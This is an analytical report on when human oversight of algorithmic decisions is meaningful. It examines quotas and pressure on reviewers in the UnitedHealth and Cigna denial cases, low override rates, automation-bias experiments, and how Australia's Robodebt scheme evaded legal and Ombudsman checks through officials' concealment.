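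Short and colleagues found that unannounced factory audits reported only slightly more violations than announced ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. Better training for auditors had a clearer effect. An experienced AI evaluator who gets on well with engineers may find more problems than a hostile one who arrives without warning.

A company can cooperate with an evaluator without choosing her, paying her or approving her report. Auditors under Gujarat's new system still arranged their visits with the plants in advance, and the plants still let them in. The auditors became more honest because the plants could no longer replace them or set their pay.

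The Gujarat example is difficult to apply to AI because plants there could not lawfully refuse an audit, whereas an AI company in a voluntary scheme can end an evaluator's access or decline to renew it. An evaluator with a damaging but uncertain finding then has to consider whether she will lose the chance to investigate further if she publishes it. Keeping quiet may seem the responsible choice, especially if she expects the next model to be more dangerous. A legal right to return would let her publish without risking her access.

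## When does a human's approval of an AI decision mean nothing?

Most people who oversee AI systems work far from the companies that build them. They are caseworkers, nurses, recruiters and prison psychologists who confirm or reject one output at a time. Their approval is evidence that an output is right only if they would have been less likely to approve a wrong one.

Suppose a system gets 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who approves 99 per cent of the correct outputs and 40 per cent of the wrong ones approves 931 cases, of which 40 are wrong. Her review cuts the error rate among approved cases from 10 per cent to about 4. If she approves 99 per cent of both kinds, that error rate is still 10 per cent. Her approval then means nothing, even though she rejects ten of every 1,000 cases and has records of her reviews to show an inspector.

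### How a quota can cancel the right to override

A reviewer needs what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Managers can remove any of these, sometimes unintentionally, without changing the written rules.

Suppose a benefits office expects each reviewer to finish 60 cases in a seven-hour day. Confirming the system's recommendation takes six minutes. Overriding it takes 26, because the reviewer must write a justification and get a supervisor's signature. Confirming all 60 cases takes six hours, and each override adds 20 minutes, so the remaining hour is enough for three. If the system makes six mistakes in a day and a reviewer spots them all, she still has to let three through or miss her quota. If the office raises the quota to 70, confirmations alone fill the day and she can't override anything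 without missing it, though she still has the right to.

In practice she would probably make time by reading the files less carefully, and so lose epistemic access instead. Exhaustion or very dull work can also weaken her self-control. By her fiftieth near-identical case, she may look at the screen without taking much in.

A reviewer's intentions can change too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also check that the hiring software is fair. If she can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable, her two duties conflict. Accountability can also discourage overrides. A reviewer who must file a report after every override, and doubts that she could defend her decision, may accept an output she thinks is wrong. A supervisor who asks about every override but never about an approval could have the same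 effect.

Threats fit this scheme less well. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and a reviewer who would lose her job for overriding an AI decision can still override it. But Sterz and colleagues also treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree, so each penalty for overriding seems to weaken oversight even while overriding remains possible.

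Some people in the industry worry about reviewers' financial interests. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. One said that a reviewer who owns company shares can't choose impartially between profit and ethics. Six described a conflict between fairness and profitability, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off on compliance. The researchers recruited people through their own networks, and the remark about shares is one person's opinion, not a report of a particular decision. The concern would still apply to many safety reviewers, since technology companies often pay staff partly in shares.

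### UnitedHealth's predicted stays

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate leads a lawsuit over nH Predict, software run by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The software estimates how long a patient will need such care by comparing the patient with about six million others.

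In 2022, naviHealth told its case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the predicted length, according to documents obtained by the health news site STAT. The company narrowed the target to 1 per cent in 2023. Case managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal, according to an Ars Technica article copied in the AI Incident Database. One former case manager told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

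STAT's award entry on the Online News Association's website calls the 1 per cent an overall target, so it may have left some room for individual patients, but not much. A case manager with 20 patients and an average prediction of 17 days would have 340 predicted days, and 1 per cent of that is 3.4 days to share among all of them. To give one patient an extra week, she would have to send others home earlier than predicted.

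UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anyone's coverage. A naviHealth spokesman said the tool's predictions "are estimates only", according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. It says they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

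The company accepts that coordinators use the predictions to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, though it says they make the final choice of date themselves. A physician could therefore judge every case honestly and still see a patient's file sooner because of the prediction. If the reported targets existed, the coordinators who decided whether to refer a patient to the physician also had a reason to want the patient's stay to end by the predicted date.

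There is also some evidence that physicians used the number. STAT reporters Ross and Herman found records in which a naviHealth medical director cited a predicted stay of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. The patient's insurer was Security Health Plan, so her case doesn't show how naviHealth treated UnitedHealthcare's members.

In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, allege that the software's "recommendations" were really orders, because staff who departed from them risked their jobs. They cite a rise in UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital, from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The figures come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. But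 naviHealth took over this work in July 2019, so the insurer changed its contractor and its software at the same time, and either change could explain the rise.

No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the patients to go ahead with their claim that UnitedHealthcare broke its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over records of coordinators' evaluations, pay and discipline. It also required documents, which the company had called irrelevant, on how UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. The court left open whether the software makes coverage decisions. The pay and discipline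 records may help answer that, because they could show what happened to staff who disagreed with the software.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The insurer Cigna used a simpler system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). It checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for each illness, which doesn't require machine learning. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors signed the denials.

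ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

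Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and that individual review would be an "administrative hassle". Another former official said the company's lawyers had approved the idea.

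PxDx's denials may often have been right, since Cigna may well not have to pay a claim that doesn't match the list. But PxDx could miss things a doctor would have found in the file. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed the deficiency his doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because there was no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial.

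According to the former employees, the doctors mainly lacked epistemic access. A stronger right to override would have made little difference to a doctor who hadn't seen the patient's records. This dispute is also unresolved. On 30 October 2026, plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

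### Why a low override rate proves little

In 2014, Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A computer calculated the profile from a questionnaire, and a clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported official figures showing that clerks did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The usual figure for how often they depart from its result is 3.2 per cent.

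Neither rate by itself proves rubber-stamping. For example, three very different hypothetical offices could each produce the Polish rate, with 58 overrides in 10,000 cases.

| Office | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful clerks | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| Bad system, careless clerks | 2,000 | 58 | 1,942 |
| Good system, clerks who override at random | 100 | about 1 | about 99 |

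To tell these offices apart, someone has to independently check how many outputs were wrong. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers can also overturn correct outputs.

Staff may also act on their disagreement with a system before it produces a result. RisCanvi relies on risk factors that prison professionals assess. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner is safe could score a borderline factor more leniently, and the tool's result would then match her view. Her judgement would have affected the result without anyone counting it as an override.

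The Polish evidence is more worrying because it includes reasons why clerks did not question the profiles. Panoptykon reported that they had too little time, feared trouble with their supervisors, and believed that the computer was objective. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal objected to its legal basis.

Successful appeals are a poor measure of error because the denials that people appeal may not be representative. The complaint against UnitedHealth puts nH Predict's error rate at 90 per cent, but HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no way to tell from these figures how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more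 likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be much lower. It could still be high, since many of these patients were old and ill and may not have been able to appeal even when the denial was wrong.

### Is it the computer or the boss?

A reviewer who approves a wrong output may be showing automation bias, or too much trust in the computer. Sterz and colleagues class automation bias as a feature of the individual, and time pressure and role conflicts as features of her surroundings. Automation bias is most likely when a system usually works, because the reviewer can then sensibly attend to something else. After a long period without bad consequences, people can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

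Office records can't show whether someone approved an AI's decision because of automation bias or fear of a supervisor, but an experiment can remove the supervisor. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races. With no AI, or with one that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants chose that group in up to 90 per cent of cases. They had no quota and no career at stake, so pressure from an employer can't explain the change.

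Even professionals seem to follow discriminatory AI advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,400 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Their decisions were less biased with the fair system, but were still affected by their own prejudices.

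One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A recruiter comparing two candidates can't tell that the software has preferred men in most of the previous hundred comparisons. In later interviews, participants also said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. No manager was watching them, so they may have brought their employers' expectations into the experiment.

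Neither experiment can show that people defer to computers in particular, because participants might have followed a human adviser just as readily. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave some participants a prediction from an algorithm and others the same prediction from a human expert. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert, including in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch benefits system, which may have made the civil servants warier than usual.

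Pressure can also lead people to rubber-stamp recommendations made by other people rather than by a computer. Debby Day reviewed cases at Cigna for 15 years, including cases that nurses had recommended for denial. Dashboards from early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article reposted by Physicians for a National Health Program. Day said colleagues told her they couldn't do the job well in that time. According to an extract on beSpacific, the quickest way to clear a case was to paste in the nurse's wording for a denial. Day checked the evidence instead and fell behind.

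Managed Healthcare Executive reported that she told ProPublica speed had come to affect raises and bonuses, while Cigna said it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors. She retired in 2022 after managers put her on a performance improvement plan. According to Newser, Cigna calls her a "disgruntled" former employee and says its policies don't encourage denials. If her account is right, replacing the nurse with better software, or training doctors about automation bias, would have left the problem as it was.

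None of these experiments varied both causes at random, which would be the best way to separate them. In such an experiment, some reviewers would get advice from a computer and others the same advice from a person. Within each group, some reviewers would face extra work or a worse rating if they overrode the advice.

A fault in a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a natural experiment by showing some call screeners wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners had access to other information about the family, while Cigna's doctors reportedly had no such information about their patients. The finding suggests that human review can still be useful despite automation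 bias and some extra paperwork.

### Does a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. He argued that such policies can do harm, because an agency can point to the human reviewer to defend a flawed system that it might have had to abandon without one. Green wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

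Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise the phrase "human in the loop" on similar grounds. Humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, means using such language to make a system look as good as possible without disclosing what the human actually does. They cite a review of more than 100 studies, which found that combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than whichever was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and combinations did better where the AI alone hadn't been better than the person. Adding a reviewer to a very accurate system may therefore make its decisions worse. But a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she catches a few catastrophic errors.

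Some protections in the General Data Protection Regulation apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may escape them by adding a token human reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Green's argument is strongest where an agency would have rejected the system without the promise of oversight. If the agency would have used the system anyway, a weak reviewer may be slightly better than none, though she can still do harm if other people stop checking decisions because they assume she has checked them.

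### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human in an automated system can absorb blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike the crumple zone, which protects the people inside the car, she protects the system and those who built it. The public and the courts hold the nearest operator responsible for a failure, even if she had little control over it.

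In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The employee behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. She was partly to blame because she could have braked, but Uber had given her a job in which people predictably stop paying attention.

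Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, which helps to show when blaming a reviewer is unfair. A benefits reviewer whose quota leaves no time to override the AI is therefore not responsible, or much less responsible, for the mistakes she lets through, even though her name is on each approval.

Cigna's doctors are harder to excuse. If the former employees are right, the doctors couldn't have known which denials were wrong, but they knew they hadn't opened the files. A physician can refuse to sign for a review she hasn't done, at some risk to her job. She is therefore responsible for signing, and the executives are also responsible because they designed a process in which her signature meant so little.

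## How did Australia's Robodebt scheme get past its legal and oversight checks?

Australia's Robodebt scheme is better documented than the UnitedHealth and Cigna cases, where much of the evidence comes from leaks and unfinished lawsuits. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an unlawful automated calculation to demand money back from people who had received welfare payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses before it reported in July 2023.

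Robodebt applied one fixed formula and used no machine learning, so the case can't show how officials would handle a system whose behaviour nobody fully understands. But AI systems face similar checks, including legal advice, approval by senior decision-makers, outside investigation and appeals. The formula was simple enough to work out on paper, so technical difficulty can't explain why the checks failed.

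### How averaging invented debts

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's income figure covered the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment, in some cases for benefits paid as far back as 2010–11.

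Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $150 without losing any of it, and then lose 50 cents for each extra dollar. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt:

- Her earnings for the year are 13 × $2,000 = $26,000.
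- Her average is $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no job.
- On that income, her benefit should have been lower by ($1,000 − $150) × 0.5 = $425.
- Her supposed debt is 13 × $425 = $5,525.

Officials had occasionally used averaging before, usually with the recipient's agreement. It works for someone with a steady income, but many people on benefits have irregular work. In 2014, the department found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients didn't respond to the department, which would leave it with only the average to use.

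When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. In his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese put the number of victims at more than 500,000. The government cancelled the debts and refunded the money. It settled the class action for A$112 million, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

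### The legal advice of 2014

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation, so its officials had to say whether the plan was lawful. The Attorney-General's Department summarised the royal commission's findings on both departments in a document that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released.

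The two departments discussed the plan in October 2014 in informal meetings without minutes. Social Services disliked the plan, and the department's lawyers advised that a debt based on "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015, an official strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, against the plan. She later agreed that the legal advice he described was unequivocal.

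Social Services sent its objections to Human Services, where Mark Withnell, a general manager, passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". They replied without answering the legal point. Withnell then redrafted the brief for the minister without mentioning averaging or new legislation, and Social Services objected again. On 20 February, Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services, signed a version that included the need to change the law but didn't make it obvious that averaging was the reason.

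Two officials who developed the plan misread a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. Neither was a lawyer, and the royal commission found no evidence that they knew at that stage that the method was unlawful. They were also under pressure to pursue more cases, and Morrison had made clear that he wanted savings. The royal commission described a perceived need to "just get it done".

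### What Cabinet was told

A committee of Cabinet had to approve the spending, and the officials who drafted the proposal had to explain to the committee what it was approving. The proposal that went to the committee on 25 March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". That assurance gave ministers little reason to look closely at the proposal, which was one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio.

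The royal commission found that Withnell deliberately misled Cabinet. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (the most senior official) of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading. In its view, she stayed silent because Morrison wanted the scheme and because the promised savings depended on averaging. Campbell accepted that the proposal was apt to mislead, but said her failure to correct it was an oversight.

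Morrison had a duty to present the proposal accurately. A month earlier he had signed a brief that said legislation was needed. The royal commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why that position had changed. He testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The commission rejected this as untrue, and he publicly rejected its findings against him.

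The findings about motive are mostly inferences. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme said it had so little direct evidence that it relied heavily on e-mails and briefs. These can establish that Withnell received the legal objections and then removed the word "averaging", but they are weaker evidence of what Campbell was thinking when she did nothing. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary at Human Services who worked with Withnell on the proposal, had died before the hearings and couldn't give her account.

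The royal commission accepted that Wilson didn't know in 2015 that averaging would go ahead. But it concluded that she had avoided asking too closely because Human Services resisted her department's advice and the minister wanted the scheme.

### What the Ombudsman received

By January 2017, people who had received false debts were complaining in the press. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, began investigating the scheme, including whether it was lawful. Wilson and her colleagues now knew that the scheme used averaging and that their own lawyers had advised against this. When they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January, they didn't mention the advice.

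Two days later, one of these colleagues asked Anne Pulford, a lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice, to advise again. Pulford now wrote that the department could use averaging as a last resort. The royal commission concluded that this advice was wrong, that she most likely knew it was, and that her colleague had pressured her, but it didn't find that the colleague had dictated the answer.

In February, the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of averaging. Pulford pointed out that the request covered the 2014 advice too, and an official drafted a reply with both documents attached. The department sent only the newer document. The royal commission found that Wilson had made that decision in order to hide the problem. She testified that she couldn't remember who had made the decision, and that it might have been her or another senior official, Catherine Halbert.

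Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed, which referred to new legislation, so the Ombudsman's office asked again. On 1 March, Social Services sent both pieces of advice and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme in response to the earlier concerns.

The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, had the 2014 advice before he published his report in April. He relied heavily on a letter from the secretary of Social Services, Finn Pratt, who said that the scheme met legislative requirements. Pratt didn't know about the 2014 advice and hadn't asked whether any advice existed. Glenn left out draft text that dealt with legality. He couldn't settle the legal question as a court could, but he could have reported that there was one. The royal commission concluded that his investigation "did more harm than good" (quoted in the Canberra Times, *Doubts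 over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant*). Both departments kept citing his report to defend the scheme.

The acting secretary of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging in early January. The royal commission found that Campbell had the work stopped because she feared the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. It also concluded that she had decided not to accept a critical and nearly finished report from the consultancy PwC.

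The department added a manual step before it used averaging to calculate a debt. This couldn't solve the legal problem, because even a careful employee would be applying an unlawful method.

### Rulings that nobody appealed

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several won in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017, the tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services could have appealed but didn't, and it kept using averaging against other people.

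The manager of the department's appeals branch accepted that not appealing meant admitting the ruling was correct. She hadn't asked for advice on what the ruling meant for the rest of the scheme. The royal commission blamed a culture in which officials couldn't reflect on serious challenges. Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, was responsible for monitoring legal issues arising from rulings, and accepted that she had failed to set up a system to do so. Other recipients were unlikely to hear about the tribunal's first-level social security decisions because it had no ready way of publishing them.

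Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against the government five times. According to The New Daily (2024), he testified that he then lost his position. The timing alone doesn't show that his rulings were the reason, but other members may have thought they were.

In early 2018, Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell as secretary of Human Services, heard about one of Carney's rulings and asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino said no. Leon testified that she later asked more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and that Musolino assured her it was. The royal commission found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for that assurance. It noted that frank advice then would have raised the question of why Musolino hadn't given it in 2017. If that was why she didn't give it, doing so became harder the longer she waited.

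### Advice left in draft

Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017. She asked to get outside legal advice, but her superiors refused. By mid-2018, a more senior official, Allyson Essex, also had doubts and ordered the advice. The law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft on 14 August. InQueensland's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear* (2022), which covers a Social Services lawyer's evidence about what followed, reports that someone described the draft as potentially "catastrophic" for the scheme.

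Social Services never had the draft legal advice finalised, although it paid the bill, as Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* points out. Its lawyers followed the usual practice of letting the officials who had requested the advice decide what to do with it. Lumley put the advice in a folder with a chronology and followed it up in December, without result.

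Essex said she had told two senior colleagues about the draft. Both denied it, and the royal commission believed them. Campbell, who by then ran Social Services, said she didn't learn of the draft until November 2019. The commission suggested, more tentatively than in its other findings, that Essex had realised the advice would be a serious problem for Campbell and dithered until she left the department.

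### How the scheme ended

Court cases finally forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. The department quickly recalculated it, and the royal commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging.

The Ombudsman, now Michael Manthorpe, planned to discuss legality in a follow-up report. Leon told him in March that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section. Later that month, government lawyers advised in a draft that Masterton had good prospects of winning. Leon didn't correct what she had told him. The royal commission found this misleading in its effect.

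It took another five months to brief the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. He concluded that the method didn't comply with the law, in an opinion that Leon received on 24 September. The minister, Stuart Robert, received the opinion five weeks later. On 19 November, Robert announced that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. On 27 November, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government agreed to court orders declaring that averaged income couldn't establish her debt.

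### Later inquiries

In a sealed chapter, the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: Morrison, Campbell, Musolino, Halbert, Wilson and Withnell. In June 2024, the anti-corruption body declined to investigate because it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. Ransley's *Robodebt corruption watchdog to reconsider decision not to investigate referrals* reported that the anti-corruption body's inspector then found that its commissioner, Paul Brereton, had engaged in misconduct by failing to deal properly with a conflict of interest. A former High Court judge reconsidered the referrals, and a deputy commissioner began an investigation in April 2025.

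In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had together broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches and Leon for 13. Leon replied that she had acted as quickly as she could to persuade a government that was committed to the scheme.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission found that the other four hadn't acted corruptly. It didn't refer anyone for prosecution, partly because criminal courts can't admit key statements that Withnell and Wilson made to the investigation.

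Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account to the scheme, called this "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objected that the hearings were private. The outcome is a reason to be less confident in the royal commission's conclusions about the four's motives than in those about Withnell and Wilson, whom two separate inquiries found to have deliberately misled others. It doesn't mean that the four did their jobs well, since someone can fail badly without being corrupt.

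### Was it informal power, incompetence or weak law?

Informal power best explains the steps at which officials knew about the legal problem and concealed it. There is good evidence of a shared expectation that officials would not deliver bad news. One of the scheme's designers described a fear of delivering it, and the royal commission thought the culture of both departments discouraged people from doing so.

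There is less evidence of punishment, which separates an informal rule from weak enforcement. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her managers and then wrote to Campbell in January 2017. Like Lumley, she seems to have been ignored rather than retaliated against. Wilson may have been motivated more by a wish to please a minister than by fear of one.

Weak rules made it easier for officials to stay silent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new cabinet proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that departments have a statutory duty to assist the Ombudsman. It also proposed that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. The three-month rule might well have changed what Essex did, because she would have had to record a reason for leaving the draft unfinished. The duty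 to assist would probably have done less to stop Wilson, who already had a direct written request. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* describes a bill the government has since put forward to create that duty. The anti-corruption body says that the reforms to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman are in place.

There was also a lot of incompetence. Officials misread the Act, overestimated the savings and had no system for learning from tribunal rulings. Christian Porter, who became Social Services minister after Morrison, assumed the cabinet process had dealt with whether the scheme was legal, although he didn't know whether the proposal had mentioned averaging.

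Nearly all these errors helped the scheme to continue, which is suspicious, but neglect usually favours a programme that is already running. And if a careless official had accidentally stopped Robodebt in 2015, no royal commission would have recorded the mistake. Officials' deliberate actions are stronger evidence that incompetence does not fully explain what happened. Withnell rewrote a brief to remove the legal problem, and Wilson's department asked for new legal advice two days after failing to tell an investigator about the old advice.

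## When do informal ties strengthen oversight?

Robodebt officials used informal contacts to keep a legal problem away from people who might have stopped the scheme. Such contacts can also bring an overseer a warning that she would never have received through official channels. Suppose an AI company's policy lists eight dangers to test for, and an engineer notices a ninth. The report form has no space for it, and the committee that could change the form next meets in March. If the engineer knows a safety reviewer well enough to mention it at lunch, the reviewer can look into it that afternoon.

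Written rules can also be wrong, and the people who work under them are often the first to find out.

### A factory where workers hid their best methods

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in southern China. Managers could see across the whole floor and monitored every line's output. Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the lines, and only three senior people at the plant knew who they were.

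Other workers taught the students quicker methods than the official ones, and told them to stop using these whenever a manager came into view. For example, workers were officially supposed to put barcodes on the parts one at a time and scan them afterwards. Instead, they scanned the barcodes while these were still on the roll, which one student estimated let them apply the barcodes at least four times faster. Output fell when managers watched, because the workers went back to the official method.

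The workers earned a flat rate, so they had no financial reason to work quickly. They also had little reason to share what they knew, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty. A training coordinator who had started on the lines said that workers easily found better methods but didn't have the data to convince anyone.

Bernstein then found in a field experiment that giving groups of workers slightly more privacy significantly improved their lines' performance, and that the improvement lasted. In a later article, *The Transparency Trap* (Harvard Business Review, 2014), he adds that people who feel exposed hide unusual behaviour to avoid explaining it, and sometimes stop experimenting altogether.

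Overseers still have reason not to leave staff alone. The experiment measured production, and finished phones are much easier to count than prevented accidents. The factory workers also hid things that managers needed to know. One student noticed that the person who recorded hourly output always wrote 240, apparently without checking the computer. Lines that needed extra workers to meet their targets sent those workers away when managers visited, so managers could keep believing that the official number of workers was enough.

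For AI oversight, the experiment suggests only that engineers may stop speculating about odd results in their team's testing channel if managers read every message there. A company could let engineers discuss early results privately but require them to send the reviewer all final results, including failures.

### Influence without authority

Overseers with little formal power often depend on personal relationships. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Most had no real authority over products. One scientist, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, summed up the instructions for a major launch three months away as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

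Product teams often had no formal duty to tell the ethics staff what they were building, so the ethics staff found out by getting to know people, running workshops and keeping in touch with anyone who seemed interested. Some of these contacts also led to productive joint projects.

Informal work sometimes led to a formal rule. Release reviews at some companies were optional at first, and ethics staff had to persuade product teams to take part, which one interviewee described as "banging on virtual doors". Leaders later made the reviews compulsory. By then the ethics staff had learned which procedures worked, and the product teams had got used to them.

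To get a product changed, ethics staff mostly argued that the change would satisfy a law or improve the product. The legal argument, which had a formal rule behind it, worked best. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, this would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Ethics staff also gained influence during public scandals, but usually lost it when the scandal ended.

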